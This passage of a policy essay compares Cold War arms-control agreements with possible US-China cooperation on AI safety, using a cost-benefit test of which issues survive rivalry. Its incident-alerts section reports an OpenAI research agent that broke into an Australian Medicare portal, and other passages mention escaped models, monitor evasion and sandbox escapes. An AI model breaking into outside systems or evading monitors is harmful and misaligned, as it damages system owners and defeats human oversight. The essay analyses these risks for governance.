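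The INF Treaty had the strictest verification of any of these cases. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice for 13 years and stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet Union, a closed state, had called inspectors spies in 1963. But in 1987 it proposed even more intrusive inspections than the treaty required, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The treaty lasted until 2019, when Washington withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

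### Agreement without a truce

| Agreement | Voice of America | Radio Liberty | Other Soviet propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Clear since the day before | Jammed | Accusations of germ warfare continued |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Clear | Jammed | Accusations of germ warfare continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | Jammed | Jammed | Accusations on the subject of the treaty itself |
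| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Jammed | Jammed | Nothing aimed at the agreement |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Clear since that spring | Jammed | Moscow had backed away from the AIDS story weeks earlier |

Rivals can reach even large agreements without a truce in their information conflict. The two governments signed all five agreements while Moscow was jamming Radio Liberty, and two of them while it was also jamming the Voice of America. On 26 May 1972, the day after the naval agreement, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles.

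The two sides' propaganda eased around the time of signing in 1963 and 1987, so a truce may help show that a leader is serious. But a truce requires little sacrifice, and Moscow could reverse it at once, as it did when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Lies about the subject of an agreement do a kind of harm that general hostility does not. Jamming broadcasts did not mislead the Americans about missiles. But the double agent falsely reported to Moscow that its treaty partner was cheating, and Soviet officials could use that belief to justify their own cheating. Faked evidence of an AI accident would do the same kind of harm.

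### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Cold War agreements bound organisations that took orders. Soviet admirals and the Pentagon could each order their captains to stop aiming at the other side's ships. But private companies build frontier AI, so Washington would need laws or contracts to make them report an accident. The Soviet biological weapons programme included Biopreparat, an organisation whose civilian status was a front. Western governments would have similar trouble identifying a Chinese company that did secret work for the state.

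Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know that it was gone, but a laboratory could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. Negotiators in 1987 could also list every missile by type and location, whereas chips are the only part of AI that inspectors could easily count.

AI falls somewhere between missiles and germ weapons in how easily rival powers can monitor it. Training a frontier model resembles running a missile factory because it takes tens of thousands of chips and a large supply of power. A finished model is more like a germ culture, which is small, easy to copy and useful for peaceful work. Many governments have concluded that nobody can monitor the germ weapons treaty, partly because the same laboratories serve medicine and war, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). If better algorithms let smaller clusters train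 dangerous models, AI will become more like germ weapons, where arms control failed.

The talks were slow. The missile negotiations lasted from 1981 to 1987, and the test ban took five years. The American lead in AI is estimated at six to nine months, so a treaty negotiated at that pace would limit systems that laboratories had long since replaced.

The American and Chinese economies are also far more entangled than the American and Soviet economies were. American trade with the Soviet Union mattered little outside grain, while China and the United States trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year and depend on each other for chips and rare earths. This gives both sides a stronger reason to avoid a breakdown, but also many ways to punish each other, and such retaliation could easily disrupt safety talks run by trade officials.

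Finally, the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The escapes of AI models in 2026 have alarmed many researchers, but neither Trump nor Xi has had a comparable scare.

### Beijing and the telephone

The American and Chinese presidents have had a crisis line since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The line was working, but Beijing refused the call. Its defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

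In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. The two countries have a 1998 maritime agreement that provides for consultations, similar to the 1972 US-Soviet naval accord but weaker. Beijing cancelled meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

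In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks that had begun only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Beijing was willing to agree on a principle while refusing regular talks on the same weapons.

The Soviet Union also cut off contacts in anger, and its negotiators walked out of the missile talks in 1983. But it treated the hotline as equipment that both sides needed. Chinese officials have often treated military contact as a favour they can withdraw, and some argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. An American warning about an escaped AI agent might therefore go unanswered if it arrived in the week of an arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing has more reason to answer such a warning than a military call, since the agent might already be inside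 Chinese networks, but it has not made answering calls a priority in past political crises.

### What carries over

The naval agreement is the best model for AI. Its rules were narrow, the people who had to follow them negotiated them, and a yearly meeting took place whether relations were good or bad. An AI version would have engineers and regulators review the year's incidents together, including minor ones. Companies would also have to take part, which the naval meetings did not require. Sending test messages would be just as easy to copy, and an unanswered test would let both governments find a problem before an emergency.

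The test ban showed that two rivals who can't agree on inspection can still ban what each can detect from outside, and this also holds for AI. Laboratories would shift to work the ban didn't cover, as weapons designers moved their tests underground. In AI, outsiders can detect only a few things, mostly what people release or let loose on public networks.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of signing a ban first and hoping to add verification later. Washington could tolerate that mistake at the time because nuclear weapons deterred a germ attack anyway. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have such a deterrent if a laboratory in the other country secretly trained a model that its own staff could not control.

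The method behind the missile treaty, in which governments listed every weapon, destroyed it and monitored the factory gates, would work for AI chips and data centres at most. The slow pace of the Cold War talks is not a good model for AI either. Negotiators could spend six years on one class of missile because the missiles of 1987 were much the same as those of 1981.

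## Which safety issues can be separated from the rivalry

An AI safety issue can be separated from the US-China rivalry if both countries would gain from an agreement on it even when they compete harder and trust each other less. The US-Soviet hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement survived later crises partly because neither side gave up much by keeping them.

### A test for separability

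A deal is worth signing for a state if

B − wT − pC > 0

- **B** is the harm the state avoids through the deal.
- **T** is the advantage over its rival that it gives up.
- **w** is how much it minds falling behind.
- **p** is the chance that the other side cheats.
- **C** is what that cheating would cost it.

Rivalry raises w and distrust raises p. An issue is separable if the result stays positive for both states as w and p rise.

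The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. For incident alerts, B = 4, T = 0.5 and C = 1. For exchanging methods of testing models, B = 3, T = 1 and C = 2, because a rival can learn something from a good test about how to build the ability it measures.

| Deal | Calmer relations (w = 1, p = 0.3) | Worse relations (w = 2, p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | 4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 | 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
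| Exchange of test methods | 3 − 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 3 − 2 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

If rivalry and distrust both double, alerts lose a quarter of their value and exchanging tests is no longer worthwhile. Any deal that requires giving up some advantage will fail if rivalry (w) rises far enough, so separability is a matter of degree. With p at 0.6, alerts remain worthwhile until w reaches 6.8, but exchanging tests is worthwhile only until w reaches 1.8.

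The formula leaves out several things, most importantly the chance that the other side cheats. Washington gains nothing from an alert system if Beijing never sends an alert, yet the formula still counts B in full. If B is multiplied by the chance that the other side complies, alerts in worse relations come out at 0.4 × 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 0, so they are more fragile than the table suggests. A test method is safer in this respect because a country keeps what it has learned whatever the other side does later.

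The values will also differ between the two states. A country that is behind may gain from a deal that removes its rival's advantage, and the rival will then refuse. The formula omits the political damage a leader suffers at home for looking soft, and the companies that would have to carry out a promise. Rivalry can also change B. Governments in a race take more risks, so the harm that an agreement could prevent may be greatest when relations are worst.

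### Two studies of where the rivals could cooperate

Two 2025 papers provide some evidence for the terms of the formula. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the IDAIS scientists' dialogues, was a lead author of both, so they come from people who favour such talks.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of technical work against four risks of cooperation. Its 22 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, based the ratings on their own judgments from the literature, not on experiments.

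| Area | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner openings to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
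| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared software or computing power. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification research are best suited to cooperation between rivals, though they do not advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

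Their ratings are rough estimates of T and C. They deliberately did not compare benefits, so the ranking does not indicate which cooperation is most worth having. Protocols score best because they record common knowledge, which probably also limits how much safety they add. The paper also warns that governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for concerns the two countries share. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages labeled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they discussed. Two authors then rated how closely the countries agreed on each topic.

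They found strong agreement on telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, red teaming, outside audits, and model registration. It was weak on privacy, liability, and disclosure of information.

The strongest agreement therefore covers ordinary product quality, while the dangers that matter most for frontier AI fall in the middle group. The study's American material is dated because it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers did not measure how consistently their coders marked passages. They caution that talks would not necessarily be most valuable where the two countries agree.

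Siddiqui and colleagues were right to leave out international declarations, because governments say things abroad that they do not apply at home. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which echoes Beijing's phrase about a "shared future for humankind", lists privacy protection among the subjects on which countries naturally agree. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that privacy was the only risk with weak overlap in domestic documents.

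### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China would give up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, because neither president would gain from giving the decision to a machine. Cheating by the other side would be dangerous, but a country's own promise would not add to the danger. The promise is therefore worth making at almost any level of hostility.

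The Lima statement supports this, since Xi affirmed the principle only months after Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks.

The principle can be separated from the rivalry only because it is narrow. Bucknall and colleagues describe the 2024 understanding as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published sentence is narrower. A ban on AI in early-warning systems would be harder to agree on. Software that spots a launch a minute sooner gives a president more time to think. Giving it up would mean losing that time, and neither side could easily check whether the other had given it up.

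### Incident alerts and the Medicare breach

An alert reveals little that helps a rival build better models, so T is small. The difficulty is deciding which events warrant an alert. A 2026 incident in Australia is a useful test.

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts tabled in parliament:

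- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but the company found no evidence that it had reached patient records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information appeared to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He still called the breach unacceptable, and three other government systems might have been compromised, according to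 Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

The US-China channel did not exist in June. Had it existed, the answer would depend on the threshold:

- **Serious damage.** The breach would not count, because its direct effects were small.
- **Intrusion into American or Chinese government systems.** It would not count, because the victim was Australian.
- **Any model that breaks into an outside system without its operator's permission.** It would count.

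Bessent described the channel as one for serious incidents. By that description, the breach probably would not have triggered an alert, although his wording does not require the victim to be Chinese.

An American company's AI agent attacked an Australian server because of the task it was given, and a question about Chinese medical spending could have led it to a Chinese one. Beijing would then have found the agent inside a government system 83 days before the company said anything. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack, EconoTimes reported. A threshold based on what the model did, rather than how much damage it caused, would best address that risk.

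The objection to such a threshold is that it would produce many alerts, most of them harmless and some embarrassing to companies. Two levels of reporting would reduce the problem. Governments would send an immediate warning if a model entered the other country's systems or was spreading out of control. They would save lesser cases for a regular review, as the American and Soviet navies did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Bucknall and colleagues add that a reporting standard has to specify who receives which information, and that existing public databases miss incidents that never reach the news.

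A channel between governments would also have fixed only a small part of the Australian delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach and another 29 to report it, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after that. A working hotline could have removed most of those nine days. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI called in September for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share threats. Shortening the earlier delay of up to 83 days would require companies to monitor their agents better and report breaches at once, so the benefit of the US-China channel depends heavily on each country's own rules for its companies.

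Alerts can be separated from the rivalry, but only barely if their benefit depends on the other side's honesty. Regular test messages and an early exchange of minor reports would help, because they would show each government whether the other uses the channel before a crisis.

### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Neither government wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen is no worse at writing software, so a company loses little by blocking such help. Each country also benefits from having safeguards, even if the other neglects its own. Bucknall and colleagues point to a similar earlier deal, in which Washington and Beijing agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

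The United States and China have taken different approaches to the danger that AI could help someone build a weapon. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents from 2023 and 2024 addressed how much more a model would help than information available online. A Chinese state institute's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later one. Its more recent frameworks cover the subject, so the gap has narrowed.

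This difference affects what a deal should say. A model can refuse every question that names a nerve agent and still help a patient user with each step of making it. If the two governments agreed only to block dangerous content, Chinese regulators could comply without testing for that kind of help.

Cybercrime is harder to separate from the rivalry. Each government suspects the other of using private hackers, and a promise to stop criminals is worth little if a state can dismiss its own contractors as criminals or protect criminals by calling them patriots. One side may also see attacks on its rival's companies as useful, which reduces its interest in preventing them. Cooperation against ransomware gangs that attack hospitals in both countries seems possible, but a general agreement on AI-enabled hacking does not.

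### Evaluation methods

Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluations carry more risk than protocols partly because the techniques used in testing can also improve the model. To measure the worst a model could do, testers must draw out its full ability. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. Tests for weapons or hacking also contain specialist knowledge, and a precise score for a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to develop it a target.

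*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic. It counts some risk evaluations as safety work that gives little competitive edge, and compares such work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so the two documents aren't independent evidence.

The comparison with aircraft makers holds for general testing methods, but not for a test of whether a model can design a virus. Researchers in both countries need to know whether a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and whether a test gives the same result when repeated. They can also share the software that runs tests, such as Britain's Inspect, without sharing the questions.

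Joint evaluation of false or biased content would probably go wrong between the United States and China, because CAISI's scoring of Communist Party narratives has already made the subject political. Bucknall and colleagues propose it as a low-risk subject because testing for it requires no military secrets. Sandbox escapes or agent hijacking would make better first subjects, since both governments would agree on what counts as a failure.

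### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its maker's controls. People in both countries have long worried about such theft. Siddiqui and colleagues found this concern in a 2021 Chinese industry report, Tencent's security guidance, and American companies' pledges from the Biden years. They suggest that both governments would fear theft by skilled private hackers.

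Each government probably fears the other more than any third party. Washington mainly wants to protect American model weights from Chinese spies, and American intelligence agencies have reasons to want Chinese laboratories poorly protected. Better security in both countries would therefore limit spying that both governments value. Beijing also has less to protect, because Chinese companies publish most of their weights.

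The US government already treats the best American models as strategic goods. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, three days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but in July still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Given these restrictions, it won't let Chinese engineers study how a laboratory guards its servers.

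Common standards are more realistic. Countries have long agreed on technical requirements for encryption while keeping their own systems secret, and Bucknall and colleagues propose doing the same for model weights. Experts could write requirements for secure hardware, or develop ways for an outsider to confirm that protections exist without seeing the weights. They would have to avoid discussing weaknesses in systems already in use.

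### Loss-of-control research

A model that escapes its operators endangers its own country first, so each side has a strong reason to want solutions and little reason to keep them from the other. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders and found that experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and evasion of oversight in Chinese official and company documents of that period, but far more in American ones. Beijing's framework has since listed such behaviour in detail.

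How much sharing safety research would help a rival depends on the kind of research. Training models with human feedback made them safer but also much more useful, so Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety work that advances capabilities. Sharing a technique like that would help a rival's products. Systems that monitor an agent and stop it when it misbehaves add little to its capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate such systems without most of the risks of evaluating models directly.

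Even here, some details should stay private, because a full description of a laboratory's monitor would help a hacker, or a future model trained on the description, evade it. The two sides could still compare how often different types of monitor fail.

Past collaboration offers some evidence that this work can continue during a rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and kept that place through years of trade war. But their complete data end in 2022, before most of the chip controls took effect, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

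### Open-weight releases

Before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Neither government has announced any result on the subject.

A limit on releases would burden China much more than the United States because Chinese companies rely on open models, so T is large for Beijing and small for Washington. If relations worsened, Beijing would become more suspicious that the limit was aimed at its industry.

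The two sides also disagree about whether releasing models openly is dangerous at all. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when Zhipu, now Z.AI, released its GLM-130B model, it argued that giving more people access to large models helps defend against harm. Many American developers agree. The argument has some merit for misinformation and software flaws, where defenders can use the same model as attackers, but little for biological weapons.

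Restrictions on releasing open models cannot be separated from the rivalry for now, but research on safeguards that survive modification can, because it would make these models safer without stopping anyone from publishing them. The two governments could also ask companies to test a model for weapons knowledge before releasing its weights, and each could enforce this at home without waiting for the other.

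### Autonomous weapons

Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military action had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. Two other events suggest that the issue can be separated from the rivalry only on the narrowest reading of what the presidents agreed.

On 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without authorising negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN describes these as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead asked a group of government experts to draft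 an international text in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. The defence news site DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo dated 30 November set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

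The three positions are compatible if the Shenzhen understanding covers only the decision to launch a major operation. A general could then order an attack in which thousands of drones choose their own targets. If the understanding covered "any military decisions", as Bessent also put it, the new command would have to keep a person involved in each strike. The United States favoured voluntary norms in Geneva, which makes this broader reading unlikely.

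Armies resist limits on autonomous weapons because autonomy is useful in combat. A drone that needs a human's approval fails when the enemy jams its radio link, while an autonomous one can keep fighting, so T is large. C is large too, because a country that kept its promise while the other cheated could lose a battle. Compliance is also very hard to check, since a drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A bilateral deal also would not bind Russia.

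Rules about how forces behave when they meet would be easier to agree on than limits on the weapons themselves. The two militaries could agree, for example, that uncrewed ships and aircraft keep a minimum distance from the other side's crewed ones in peacetime. Each crew could see for itself whether the other side complied.

### Limits on development

A cap on training, or a slowdown in automated AI research, could prevent more harm than any other deal, but it still fails the test. With illustrative values of B = 10, T = 6 and C = 8, the result in calmer relations (w = 1, p = 0.3) is 10 − 6 − 2.4 = 1.6, so both governments should sign. When w rises to 2 and p to 0.6, the result falls to 10 − 12 − 4.8 = −6.8.

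Verification solves only part of this problem. Perfect inspections would reduce p to zero by assuring a government that its rival is not cheating, but they wouldn't make it care less about its relative position. With w at 2, the result would still be 10 − 12 = −2.

The Trump administration cares a great deal about competing with China on AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, ABC News reported. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

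Some supporters of the American lead hoped to avoid the conflict by getting far enough ahead first. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe and oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that he assumed the United States would consider such a regime important. That assumption looks doubtful, because in 2026 the administration has rejected calls for a slowdown while the United States still has a lead.

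*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has lagged the United States by an average of about seven months since 2023. A joint cap would therefore let China reach the capped level within about that time. Beijing also distrusts any cap that Washington proposes, so both governments can believe they would lose from one.

B, the value a government places on the harm avoided, is the most likely to change. In the example, a government in a tense relationship would sign only if B were above 16.8, compared with a threshold of 10 at the start. A serious accident could raise a leader's estimate of B that far, but years of technical talks probably could not.

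### Verdicts

| Issue | Separable? | What decides it | Deal most likely to survive worse relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Neither side gains by letting a machine decide | The existing principle, extended to other nuclear powers |
| Incident alerts | Yes, if both sides use them | Alerts give away little but depend on honest reporting | Prompt warnings when a model enters the other country's systems |
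| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Yes for biological and chemical weapons, partly for cybercrime | Both fear terrorists, but each suspects the other's hackers | Tests of whether a model helps someone make a weapon |
| Evaluation methods | Partly | General methods are safe to share, while weapons and hacking tests are not | Common ways to check that a test is reliable |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Each side fears theft by the other most | Published standards for secure hardware |
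| Loss-of-control research | Yes for containment and monitoring, partly for training methods | Some safety techniques also improve a rival's products | Comparisons of how often monitors and sandboxes fail |
| Open-weight releases | No | Limits would mostly restrain Chinese companies | Research on safeguards that users can't easily remove |
| Autonomous weapons | No | They offer a military advantage, and cheating is hard to see | Rules for encounters between uncrewed and crewed forces |
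| Limits on development | No | Both governments fear falling behind more than they trust a cap | Joint preparation of verification methods |
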